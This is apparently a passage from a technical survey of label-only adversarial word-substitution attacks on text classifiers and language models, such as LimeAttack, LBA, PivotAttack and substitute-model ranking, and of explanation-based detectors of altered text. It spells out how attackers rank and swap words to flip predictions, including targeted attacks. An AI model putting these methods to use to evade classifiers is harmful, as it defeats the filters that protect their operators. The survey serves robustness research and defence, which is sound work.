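| SST-2 film reviews (2) | 27.8% | 26.1% (LeapAttack) |
| AG's News (4) | 14.6% | 13.7% (LeapAttack) |
| Yahoo Answers (10) | 37.4% | 36.3% (HLBB) |

Zhu and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts per dataset. Their formula divides the number of misclassified texts by the sample size, so taken literally it also counts texts that BERT had misclassified before the attack. BERT was 86% accurate on MR, so on that reading about half of the 29.2% would be errors BERT made without LimeAttack. The researchers may have excluded such texts without adjusting the formula.

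LimeAttack had the highest average in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, which also included a CNN and an LSTM, but its leads are small. In 8 of the 48 comparisons with other individual attacks, the p-value was above 0.05, including the comparison with TextHoaxer on MR (0.067). These tests also account only for the randomness of the attacks, because all five runs used the same texts. A different sample of 1,000 reviews could easily change a 2.2-point lead by another 2.2 points.

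LimeAttack's lead also depends on the small query budget. With 2,000 queries, it was ahead of every competing attack in four of seven comparisons, tied in one and behind in two. The caption of one table gives the budget as 1,000, but the same figures appear elsewhere under 2,000.

A better test of the ranking is Zhu and colleagues' random-order control, run against BERT with up to 1,000 queries. On MR, LimeAttack succeeded on 39.3% of the reviews with LIME's ranking and 30.1% with a random one. On SST-2, it succeeded on 36.5% and 32.1%. The LIME version also used slightly fewer queries on average, even though it needed extra queries for the masked copies. So ranking words from labels alone helped here, unlike the deletion ranking in Berger and colleagues' test, where strict limits left few replacements to try. LimeAttack has many candidates per word but may change only one word in an average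 review, which probably makes the choice of word more important.

Zhu and colleagues replaced LIME with SHAP and with a decision tree, which can represent combinations of words, but these more elaborate explanations added little.

| Ranking | CNN on MR, 100 queries | CNN on MR, 2,000 queries | BERT on SST-2, 100 queries | BERT on SST-2, 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 49.9% | 59.4% | 27.8% | 42.5% |
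| SHAP | 49.7% | 61.2% | 27.7% | 44.3% |
| Decision tree | 50.1% | 61.6% | 27.9% | 44.1% |

With so few labels, the choice of model for interpreting them makes no visible difference. At 2,000 queries, SHAP gained just under two percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues also removed the query limit and compared LimeAttack with attacks that use probabilities. Against BERT on MR, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of the reviews with an average of 821 queries, while TextFooler, which uses probabilities, succeeded on 46.5% with an average of 51. LimeAttack therefore matched TextFooler's success rate using only labels, but it needed 16 times as many queries. It also had the advantage of beam search, and TextFooler might have succeeded more often than LimeAttack with the same search.

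### Starting from a misclassified text

Competing attacks work in the opposite direction from LimeAttack. They replace many words with random synonyms until the label changes, then try to make the text closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), which introduced HLBB, improves a population of such texts with a genetic algorithm. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate which direction in the embedding space would improve the text. *HQA-Attack* (2024) first restores original words, then improves the remaining changes one at a time.

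The altered text often lies close to the boundary between two classes, where changing a single word can change the label, so one-word tests become informative again. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this by swapping words in a misclassified text and learning each word's importance from the resulting label changes.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by having the attacker count how often changes at each position have produced a wrong label. Before querying the model with a new version, the attacker weighs this count together with the text's similarity to the original, its grammar and its fluency, and skips most of the unpromising versions. In a test on MR, adding these counts to the text-quality measures raised the share of tried versions that received a wrong label from 21.8% to 28.8%.

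The next table shows their results against BERT on MR with 100 queries. TextFooler is the only attack in it that sees probabilities.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51.9% | 13.9% | 0.861 |
| HLBB | 93.6% | 27.2% | 0.747 |
| TextHoaxer | 93.6% | 16.9% | 0.842 |
| LeapAttack | 93.6% | 17.0% | 0.844 |
| HQA-Attack | 93.6% | 16.2% | 0.854 |
| LBA | 93.6% | 12.4% | 0.869 |

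The five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share the same random starting texts. An attack succeeds once a starting text gets a wrong label, and the rest of the search only brings that text closer to the original. Guo and colleagues did not limit changes to 10%, so the 93.6% isn't comparable with LimeAttack's 29.2%. The query limit also puts TextFooler at a disadvantage, since it normally uses 110 queries on these reviews, about 20 of them to rank words. Random replacement can produce a wrong label sooner.

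LBA can also change a review's meaning. Ten volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of its altered MR reviews, compared with 90.6% of its altered IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long. GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly but only 66.2% of those LBA had altered with 50 queries. Up to a quarter of the successes on short reviews may therefore be cases where the edits changed the opinion expressed and BERT classified the new text correctly.

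### Attacks on language models

The first label-only tests on large language models date from 2023, when Zhu and colleagues used LimeAttack on 100 MR reviews, with 100 queries each, against models that received only a prompt. The attack succeeded on 25% of the reviews with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 61% with GPT-3. With only 100 reviews, the true rate for ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are more robust. If their success rates include reviews that the models had misclassified before the attack, those errors explain part of the difference, because ChatGPT had misclassified 8% of the reviews and GPT-3 18%.

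LBA was tested more recently, but not on more recent targets. With 50 queries per MR review, it fooled Llama 2 on 89.6% of the reviews and a GPT-4o mini model on 71.7%. The identifier Guo and colleagues give for the GPT-4o mini model belongs to a text-to-speech model, so it is probably a mistake. Fooling GPT-4o mini required changing 19.8% of the words, about four in a 20-word review. The volunteers judged only texts altered to fool BERT, so it's unclear how many of these more heavily altered reviews kept their meaning.

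Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, return to LimeAttack's approach of starting from the original text, but they look for groups of words instead of scoring each word. For a group S, they estimate

p(S) = the share of masked copies that keep the original label when all the words in S remain.

The attacker starts with the single word that has the highest p(S) and adds words until p(S) exceeds 0.85. In the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" has the highest value of any single word but does not exceed 0.85, while "great" and "character" together do. The attacker then replaces these words with synonyms. To save queries, the attacker uses a statistical procedure that sends more copies for the groups whose ranking is still uncertain.

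That procedure has a mathematical guarantee, but it is very weak at the published settings. With a tolerance of 0.9 and an error probability of 0.85, the chosen group's p(S) is guaranteed only to be within 0.9 of the best, with a probability of at least 15%. The method therefore has to be judged by its results. The table gives success rates with 100 queries.

| Target | MR, PivotAttack | MR, LimeAttack | SST-2, PivotAttack | SST-2, LimeAttack |
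|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 40.1% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B, prompt only | 62.2% | 51.2% | 54.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompt only | 44.1% | 43.1% | 52.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on the task | 32.1% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 25.6% |

PivotAttack is ahead in every row. However, LimeAttack's result for BERT on MR is 11 points higher here than in its original paper, at the same budget, so the set-up can affect results more than the choice of method. The two versions of LimeAttack may also differ, since Liang and colleagues criticise it for choosing words such as "of" and "it", which the original removes as stop words. Their highest figure, 93.5% on Yahoo Answers against the prompted Qwen model, means little because that model classified only 23.7% of the questions correctly before the attack.

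Their further objection, that LimeAttack scores words independently, is only partly true, because its copies lack several words at once and a joint effect, like that of "dull" and "tedious", appears in both coefficients. In PivotAttack, "dull" alone passes the test because keeping it is enough to keep the review negative, but replacing it doesn't change the label while "tedious" remains. A group of words can be sufficient for the label without being necessary for it. If the first group fails, PivotAttack moves on to other highly ranked words. When Liang and colleagues chose the group at random in attacks on an LSTM, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews, so most of the successes didn't depend on finding the right group.

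LBA and PivotAttack have no published results against a GPT-6, Claude or Gemini model, and the small models in the last table are poor substitutes for them.

### Why labels make it harder to choose the target

LimeAttack, LBA and PivotAttack count any wrong class as a success, and most of their datasets have only two classes, so their results don't measure how well an attack can steer a text toward one wrong class rather than another. The rest of this section is inferred from how the methods work.

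A label-only attacker could construct a differential score by fitting two linear models to the same masked copies. The response is 1 in the first model if the classifier assigns a copy to the current class A, and 1 in the second if it assigns the copy to the target class B. The attacker could then use the difference between a word's two coefficients in place of S_A(w) − S_B(w).

Suppose the attacker masks a 43-word World item 43 times and gets back 30 copies labelled World, 9 Business, 4 Science/Technology and none Sports. For Sports, the response is 0 in every copy, so every coefficient is 0. The differential score for Sports then equals the score for World, and the targeted ranking is the same as the untargeted one. With score access, the attacker might have seen the probability of Sports rise from 0.01 to 0.04 when a certain word was missing, but the labels do not show this change.

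Testing more masked copies helps only slowly. If 1% of masked copies would receive the target label, there is a 65% chance that none of 43 copies does, and the attacker would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That copy would probably be missing many words, with no indication of which ones mattered. Masking also only removes evidence, so a World item with no words typical of Sports may never be labeled Sports, however many words are masked. Or it may receive that label only when almost no words are left and the classifier falls back on a default class, which reveals little about the item's own words.

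The attacker can still learn about any other class that appears among the labels. In the example, the attacker can compare the 9 Business copies with the 30 World copies. Words that are missing more often from the Business copies probably support World, so the attacker should replace them. A word present in all 9 Business copies may support Business, so the attacker should keep it. If masking removes each word half the time, an irrelevant word has a 1 in 512 chance of being present in all 9. Across 43 words, the chance that this happens at least once is still about 8%. For a target that never appears, such as Sports, the attacker could first move the text towards Business and then mask the altered version, hoping that Sports then appears. But those first changes count towards the edit limit and may lead in the wrong direction.

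The attacker can also start with a version of the text that the model labels Sports, then restore original words as long as that label remains. From each answer at this stage, the attacker learns directly whether the text is still in the target class. Finding the starting version is difficult because random synonyms mostly preserve the topic. If only one version in 200 is labelled Sports, finding it takes 200 queries on average, twice LimeAttack's entire budget. A real sports report would receive the label immediately, but synonym swaps can't turn it into the original item.

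## Ranking words on a substitute model

An attacker who gets only labels from the target can get probabilities from a substitute model, which is a classifier the attacker controls and uses for the same task. The substitute has no query limit and returns a probability for every class, including classes it rarely predicts. For the World item that never received the label Sports, the attacker could compute differential scores on the substitute and get a word ranking aimed at Sports without querying the target.

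Such an attack may rely on two assumptions: that both models rely on the same words, and that the same replacements mislead both.

### The same words but different replacements

In a hypothetical example, two classifiers give these probabilities of "negative" to a short review that calls a film dull.

| Version of the review | Substitute | Target |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" (original) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
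| Word removed | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| "stodgy" | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| "leaden" | 0.86 | 0.44 |

The deletion score of "dull" is 0.50 in both models, so the word is equally important in both. But replacing it with "stodgy" fools only the substitute, and replacing it with "leaden" fools only the target. This could happen if "stodgy" appeared in the target's training reviews but not in the substitute's. Hauser and colleagues found that most replacement words are rare in the training data, so whether a replacement works may depend on which texts the model was trained on.

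An attacker who can query the target needs only the shared ranking to pick "dull" as the word to replace, and can then try both synonyms on the target. An attacker who has to send a finished text without testing it first would choose "stodgy" and fail.

### Learning the ranking from similar texts

Explain2Attack, which Hossam and colleagues published in 2020, takes only the ranking from a substitute. The attacker doesn't have the target's training data and instead uses labelled texts from a similar domain, such as Yelp reviews of businesses if the target classifies film reviews. On these texts the attacker trains two networks together. One, the selector, picks k words from each text, and the other has to predict the label from those words alone. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the selected words X_S and the label Y,

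I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y | X_S) is the uncertainty that remains once the words are known. If half the reviews are positive, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the selected words always make one label 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the words provide 0.53 bits. An exact solution is impractical, so the training maximises a lower bound instead.

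The attacker then discards the second network. The selector computes a number for every word before it picks its k words, and the attacker uses these numbers as importance scores. The rest of the attack works like TextFooler, so it still requires score access to the target, though not for the ranking.

Explain2Attack and TextFooler lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, differing by at most 0.6 percentage points. In the table below, queries per success are the average number of queries divided by the fall in accuracy. Each cell gives TextFooler's figure first.

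| Target and reviews | Queries per text | Queries per success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 981 / 874 | 1,221 / 1,080 | 18.7 / 22.0 |
| BERT, MR | 182 / 184 | 238 / 240 | 4.2 / 4.8 |
| CNN, IMDB | 444 / 405 | 512 / 466 | 5.8 / 9.1 |
| CNN, MR | 113 / 109 | 144 / 138 | 2.3 / 2.8 |
| CNN, Amazon films | 379 / 349 | 439 / 405 | 5.0 / 6.5 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 500 / 441 | 564 / 497 | 7.6 / 11.3 |
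| LSTM, MR | 118 / 114 | 147 / 144 | 2.5 / 2.9 |
| LSTM, Amazon films | 393 / 369 | 440 / 415 | 7.0 / 8.7 |

TextFooler uses about 215 queries to rank the words of an average IMDB review. Explain2Attack skips these queries but uses only 40 to 107 fewer in total, so it must use roughly 110 to 175 more than TextFooler to find replacements. On the 20-word MR reviews, the extra queries for replacements cancel most or all of the saving.

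The likely cause is a less accurate ranking, because Explain2Attack changed more words in all eight tests. Hossam and colleagues also report queries per changed word, and Explain2Attack does better on this measure in every test. But changing more words lowers this number, even though needing to change more words is a disadvantage for the attacker.

They also report results only for the substitute dataset that worked best for each target, and a real attacker would have to try several to find it. They compare the selector only with TextFooler's ranking, not with random order, which also needs no ranking queries. It therefore remains unclear how much the selector contributes.

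The selector also gives each word only a single score for how informative it is about the label in general, so an attacker can't use it to compute the differential score for a targeted attack. Computing that score requires a substitute that returns class probabilities.

The selector learns from the dataset's labels, which may differ from the target's predictions. *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaced the labels with the probabilities the target gave to the same texts. The average number of queries per attack fell by 4% to 14% in three of four tests, but rose from 440 to 653 in the fourth, against an LSTM on IMDB. When the selector instead learned from the target's outputs for 5,000 of the target's own test texts, queries fell by 3% and 5% in two tests and hardly changed in the other two.

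These averages leave out the queries needed to train the substitute model. The Yelp training set contains 560,000 reviews. If the target has to process each review once and each attack then uses 57 fewer queries, it takes about 9,800 attacks to offset the training queries. With 5,000 training texts and 20 fewer queries per attack, it takes about 250 attacks.

### Replacements that fool several substitutes

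An attacker who can't test replacements on the target can test them on several substitutes, hoping that a change that fools many models exploits a shared weakness. Chiramal and Soh rank words with LIME, swap in WordNet synonyms and keep the altered texts that fool at least half of the substitutes.

The main table reports results for 12 variants of a single text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." The models had been trained to classify sentiment in IMDB film reviews, which are unlike this text. The variants changed the prediction from negative to positive at very different rates.

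| Model | Share of variants that fooled it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 11 of 12 |
| Funnel | 33.3% | 4 of 12 |
| RoBERTa | 8.3% | 1 of 12 |
| DistilBERT | 0% | 0 of 12 |

For this text, none of the replacements that fooled BERT fooled DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it. This single example shows that replacements can fail to transfer even between closely related models.

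The test can't show how often this happens. The eight variants that Chiramal and Soh list all alter the same word, "Poor", and one of them only makes it lower case, so the 12 variants are not independent trials. Even 12 independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The table also doesn't test LIME's ranking, because there is no comparison with variants that alter a different word.

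Chiramal and Soh then took the variant with "short stability", which had fooled two of three substitutes, and found that it also fooled three other models. One was RoBERTa, which labelled it positive with 91.4% confidence. Only one variant in the main table fooled RoBERTa, with 91% confidence, so it was probably the same one. If so, the variants with "hapless" and "inadequate", which had also fooled two of the three substitutes, must have failed against RoBERTa. One success in three is little support for the claim that adding substitutes dramatically improves transfer.

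*SEP-Attack* uses several substitutes more systematically. For a text X with the correct class y, it combines them in the score

δ(X) = Σ wₙ · [pₙ(y | X) − max pₙ(k | X)],

where pₙ is the probability from the n-th substitute, wₙ is its weight, and the maximum runs over the wrong classes. A low score means that the correct class has little or no lead. The attacker can't know which substitute most resembles the target, so the attack runs repeatedly with different sets of weights.

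The method also allows for errors in the ranking. The attacker first changes more words than the limit permits, then restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves δ lowest. This can undo unnecessary changes. An attack counts as successful if any of the finished texts fools the target, so its success rate is hard to compare with that of an attack that sends only one text. If each text had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time.

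### New texts built from high-scoring words

Word scores can also guide the writing of entirely new texts, so no particular replacement has to fool both models. *NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) tested this idea on tasks including natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

They scored words with LIME or Integrated Gradients and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to reconstruct each text from its high-scoring words and its label. They then generated new examples by giving GPT-2 high-scoring words with a different label. For instance, in the pair "It was sunny outside" and "it was too dark to see anything outside", the second statement contradicts the first. GPT-2 might receive "sunny" and "dark" with the label for "follows" and write a new pair around them. If the classifier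 associates these words with contradiction, it may label the new pair a contradiction even when the second statement follows from the first. People then judged the correct label of each new pair, because GPT-2 may write a pair that doesn't match the label it was given.

The table gives the results for 150 examples per method. The word scores came from the original classifier, a DeBERTa model, and the second classifier was a BERT model. HotFlip is a word-swapping attack that uses gradients.

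| Method | Judged natural | Fooled original classifier | Fooled second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| HotFlip | 64% | 33% | 38% |
| New texts, LIME | 73% | 31% | 43% |
| New texts, Integrated Gradients | 89% | 27% | 42% |

The new texts read more naturally, and they fooled the second classifier more often than the one whose word scores guided their generation. Good transfer probably doesn't explain this, because the second classifier was trained for a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and may misclassify many ordinary pairs too. Without its error rate on such pairs, we can't tell how much the word scores contributed. The method also produces new texts instead of altering a given one, so it can reveal a classifier's weaknesses but can't move a particular news item into a chosen class.

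### Do different models rely on the same words?

Two models can make the same prediction using different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores between models on inputs where their predictions matched, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Across 24 datasets, the correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons, and in 76.8% the models differed on at least one of the top three features.

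Models of the same type usually agreed more. The average correlation was 0.68 between two models based on decision trees and 0.42 between a tree-based and a linear model. But sharing a type made little difference for neural networks. The average correlation was 0.55 between two small networks and 0.51 between a network and a model of another type.

Most of these datasets are tabular, and none of the models is a language model. One dataset consists of 856 word features, and more than 60% of its comparisons fell below 0.5. But a short document contains few of those words, so much of the disagreement may be about how to rank words that hardly matter.

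The evidence for large language models is more encouraging for an attacker. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted LIME to one model's answers and tested how well the resulting linear model predicted another model's answers on masked film-review sentences. An explanation from Qwen 2.5 7B, which can run on a home computer's graphics card, predicted 89% of GPT-4o's answers, but one from the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, predicted only 26%.

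The 89% overstates the agreement. In a two-class task, a figure as low as 26% suggests that the smallest model gave the same answer to almost every masked copy. If so, GPT-4o gave the other answer about 74% of the time, so always guessing that answer would have been about 74% accurate. Two linear models can also make the same predictions but rank the words differently. If either "dull" or "tedious" is enough to make a review negative, the predictions don't depend on which word has the larger coefficient.

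In another experiment, Liu and colleagues directly tested how well one model's ranking works on another. They removed the least important worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts for as long as its performance stayed above 90% of the original level. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5% of the examples with GPT-4o's own ranking, 55.4% with a ranking from a smaller Qwen model and 45.9% in random order. The Qwen model's ranking kept about two thirds of the advantage over random order. However, the experiment ranked whole examples rather than words, and most of the tasks involved answering questions.

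*Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs* (2025) found that the most informative words chosen by older models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA, overlapped more than expected by chance for each of 50 texts. The models were continuing texts rather than classifying them.

No published study appears to have compared word rankings between a BERT-type classifier and a large language model. The closest evidence is a comparison of their results on product reviews in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026). Three large language models agreed with one another on about 98% of correct results, but with mDeBERTa, a smaller classifier, on about 91%. Their errors and mDeBERTa's overlapped by only about 24%. A large language model may therefore be a better substitute for another than a BERT-type classifier is, though errors on ordinary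 reviews don't show which words caused them.

Any such comparison would also have to separate the effect of the models from that of the explanation method. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to the same classifier and found an average overlap of 0.31, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten words, that means about five in common. If two rankings of one model can differ this much, a low overlap between two models' rankings doesn't prove that the models rely on different words.

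### Does the chosen class carry over?

Findings differ on how often altered texts fool a second model. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* concluded that attacks on text lose much of their effect on a new model, but *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports a success rate above 80% for texts transferred between a BERT classifier and a CNN. The 2024 paper also describes a targeted attack on an emotion dataset, but only against the model the texts were made for.

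Research on images provides direct evidence that targeted errors transfer less often than untargeted ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, note that targeted examples tend to transfer less between image classifiers with different designs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes transferable targeted examples as much harder to make than untargeted ones. Springer and colleagues substantially improved targeted transfer by training the substitute to resist small adversarial changes. No published study appears to have tested either finding on text classifiers.

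There is reason to expect the same pattern for text, because a text that fools the target model may not get the label the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker alters 100 World items until the substitute labels them all Business, and the target model misclassifies 30 of them. If these errors are spread evenly over the three wrong topics, only 10 are labeled Business. That number would be higher if the target model tends to confuse World with Business, but then an untargeted attack would produce many of the same errors. To measure whether aiming at a chosen class transfers, a study would have to send the target model both texts aimed at Business and texts altered without a chosen class, and compare how many of each it labels Business.

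## Detecting altered text from its explanation

The explanation scores that help an attacker choose words can also help a classifier's owner notice the attack. The owner computes these scores for each incoming text, and a second classifier, the detector, predicts from their pattern whether the text has been altered.

### Why altered text reacts differently

In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) give the example of a review that calls a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then labelled the review positive. The table shows the predicted class's lead over the other class, in logits, when one word is missing. A negative lead means the prediction changes.

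| Word removed | Original review, lead of "negative" | Altered review, lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |

None of these removals changes the prediction for the original review, but removing either replacement word from the altered one does. This is partly because greedy attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, so without the last swap the text would still have its original label. The rest of the altered review is also less stable. Removing "absolutely", which the attack left alone, lowers the lead by 3.23 in the altered review but by only 0.03 in the original.

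### From image signatures to text

Detecting attacks from SHAP values was first tested on images. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed the values not for the pixels but for the neurons in the last layer before the output, which represent high-level features. They used 64 neurons and 10 classes, so each colour photograph had 640 values, which they called its signature. Images of the same class had similar signatures. When an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat, the signature kept part of the car pattern and gained part of the cat pattern.

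A neural network trained on these signatures gave an altered photograph a higher score than an ordinary one about 97% of the time, and did equally well on handwritten digits. The figure hardly changed when Fidel and colleagues tested the detector on attacks they had left out of its training. Their attacks were all targeted, with the target class chosen at random, whereas research on text detectors has relied on untargeted attacks.

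In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) adapted the method. They trained an LSTM to classify texts cut or padded to 100 words, then attacked it with PWWS, which uses WordNet synonyms. They used DeepSHAP to compute a value for each word and class, which gave 200 numbers for a film review and 400 for an AG's News item. Finally, they trained detectors on equal numbers of original and altered texts, keeping 20% of the data for testing.

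They tried three kinds of detector: a small neural network, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups by the widest possible gap. The table shows each detector's accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Texts | Neural network | Random forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 100,000 | 90% | 91% | 90% |
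| IMDb | 3,580 | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| SST-2 | 3,162 | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Yelp | 940 | 94% | 84% | 89% |

The Yelp figures come from only 188 test texts, so they are uncertain by several percentage points. A two-dimensional map of the AG's News signatures shows why simple detectors are enough. Ordinary items form four groups, one for each topic, and most altered items form a separate group regardless of their original topic.

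### The frequency-based baseline

Huber and colleagues compared their detector with the one in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), which needs no explanations. Mozes and colleagues observed that attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones, so their detector replaces each rare word with a more frequent synonym or neighbour. It flags the text if these replacements lower the probability of the predicted class by more than a set threshold.

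In one example from Mozes and colleagues, PWWS replaced "smart" and "sweet" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous" in a positive review of a comedy, and the classifier labelled the review negative. The detector changed the words back, and the classifier was again 99.9% confident that the review was positive. Mozes and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts in their validation data.

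Both papers report F1 scores, which combine the share of altered texts that the detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are altered. Against PWWS on an LSTM, Mozes and colleagues' frequency-based detector scored 0.77 on IMDb and 0.63 on SST-2. Huber and colleagues' best SHAP detectors scored 0.96 and 0.77, leads of 19 and 14 points. But Huber and colleagues' F1 scores equal their accuracy in every case, which suggests that they averaged F1 over altered and unaltered texts, whereas Mozes and colleagues' scores appear to cover only altered texts. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the frequency-based detector's F1 scores correspond to accuracies of about 80% and 70%, so the SHAP detectors' leads in accuracy would be about 16 and 7 points.

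The comparison also favours the SHAP detector because Huber and colleagues trained it on the same attack they tested it on, while Mozes and colleagues tuned theirs on a simpler synonym attack.

### Training data and transfer

The SHAP detector needs a few thousand examples. Its score levelled off at about 3,000 texts for the random forest and 4,000 for the neural network. Huber and colleagues describe this as a test on IMDb, but it used up to 10,000 texts and they had only 3,580 from IMDb. The data must have come from AG's News, as the label on their graph indicates.

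The detector transfers poorly to other datasets, even between film reviews. The table shows F1 scores for the neural network.

| Trained on | Tested on IMDb | Tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Yelp | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Huber and colleagues find the Yelp results promising because they are close to the frequency-based detector's scores. But if their F1 is an average over original and altered text, guessing would score about 0.50, so the detectors trained on IMDb and SST-2 were almost useless on each other's data.

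The format of the signature may be partly responsible, because each number belongs to a fixed position in the text. An SST-2 sentence has about 20 words, so about 80 of the 100 positions are padding, whereas a typical IMDb review fills them all. A detector trained on one dataset therefore receives very different inputs when it is applied to the other.

### Removing one word at a time

The detector of Mosca and colleagues needs no SHAP values to detect an attack. For each word, it uses the lead shown in the first table,

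WDR(i) = f_y(X∖i) − max f_k(X∖i),

where f_y is the logit of the class predicted for the full text, and the maximum runs over the other classes. WDR stands for word-level differential reaction. Since this is a difference between logits, the defender can compute it from class probabilities alone.

The detector receives the scores in sorted order, which removes their positions. It takes only one score per word, however many classes there are, so the same detector can handle both film reviews and news. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them altered by PWWS. On new reviews, it flagged 95.2% of the altered texts and 10.5% of the originals.

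They then tested the detector on other datasets and attacks without retraining it. In all the results below, the classifier under attack was DistilBERT. IGA is a genetic algorithm. The short reviews average about 20 words.

| Test | Altered texts flagged | F1 | F1 of frequency-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 94.2% | 92.1 | 89.5 |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 97.3% | 94.2 | 86.0 |
| IMDb, IGA | 95.5% | 88.5 | 83.8 |
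| IMDb, BAE | 96.3% | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| AG's News, PWWS | 96.1% | 93.1 | 89.5 |
| Short reviews, PWWS | 85.1% | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| Short reviews, BAE | 82.2% | 68.5 | 29.4 |

The detector therefore worked well on attacks it had not seen in training, and it transferred much better than the SHAP detector. It scored lower than the frequency-based detector in only five of the 28 test settings. Its lead over that detector is probably exaggerated, though, because the two columns again seem to use different versions of F1. The frequency-based detector's score of 29.4 would be about 49 if F1 were averaged over altered and unaltered texts.

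The detector is least reliable on short reviews. Many of them contain only one or two words of opinion, so removing one of those words can change the prediction even if nobody has altered the text. The scores in the table imply that the detector flagged more than a third of the unaltered short reviews.

In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) retested both detectors against PWWS with 14 combinations of dataset and classifier, training the word-removal detector separately for each dataset. The frequency-based detector was more accurate in 10 of the 14. It averaged 83% on short reviews, compared with 67% for the word-removal detector, but on AG's News the word-removal detector was more accurate, with 93% compared with 90%. Rusert didn't test them against BAE, where the frequency-based detector had done worst in Mosca and colleagues' tests. Replacing rare words therefore works at least as well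 as word removal against PWWS on reviews, but probably generalises less well to other attacks.

### Newer detectors and unfamiliar attacks

Several detectors published in 2025 also use word importance, including those in *Can Interpretability of Deep Learning Models Detect Textual Adversarial Distribution?* (Alhazmi, Aljubairy and colleagues, 2025) and *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025). GPS uses gradients to rank the words by importance, then masks the top 20 one at a time. Each time, it measures how far the text's internal representation moves by taking the cosine distance between the model's average final-layer vectors before and after masking. A neural network then uses the importance scores and distances, in word order, to classify the text as altered or unaltered. Tuck and Verma tested GPS on several unfamiliar attacks.

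Tuck and Verma tested GPS, and a version of it that masks random words, on RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers with three datasets and three attacks. Averaged over the 18 combinations, accuracy was about 88.5% with the gradient ranking and 77.5% with random words, so the explanation added 11 percentage points. Masking random words was still far better than guessing. Masking moved the representation about twice as far in altered texts as in ordinary ones, however the words were chosen. Like the effect of removing "absolutely", this suggests that an attack makes the whole text less stable.

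In the next test, Tuck and Verma trained the detectors on one attack and tested them on another, using IMDb and Yelp reviews. TextShield, an earlier detector, combines several gradient-based importance scores. The sharpness detector measures how quickly the model's error can grow near the text and doesn't use word importance. The figures are F1 scores.

| Trained on → tested on | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
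|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler → DeepWordBug | 0.915 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug → TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 0.839 | 0.794 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack → TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| BERT-Attack → DeepWordBug | 0.862 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.839 |

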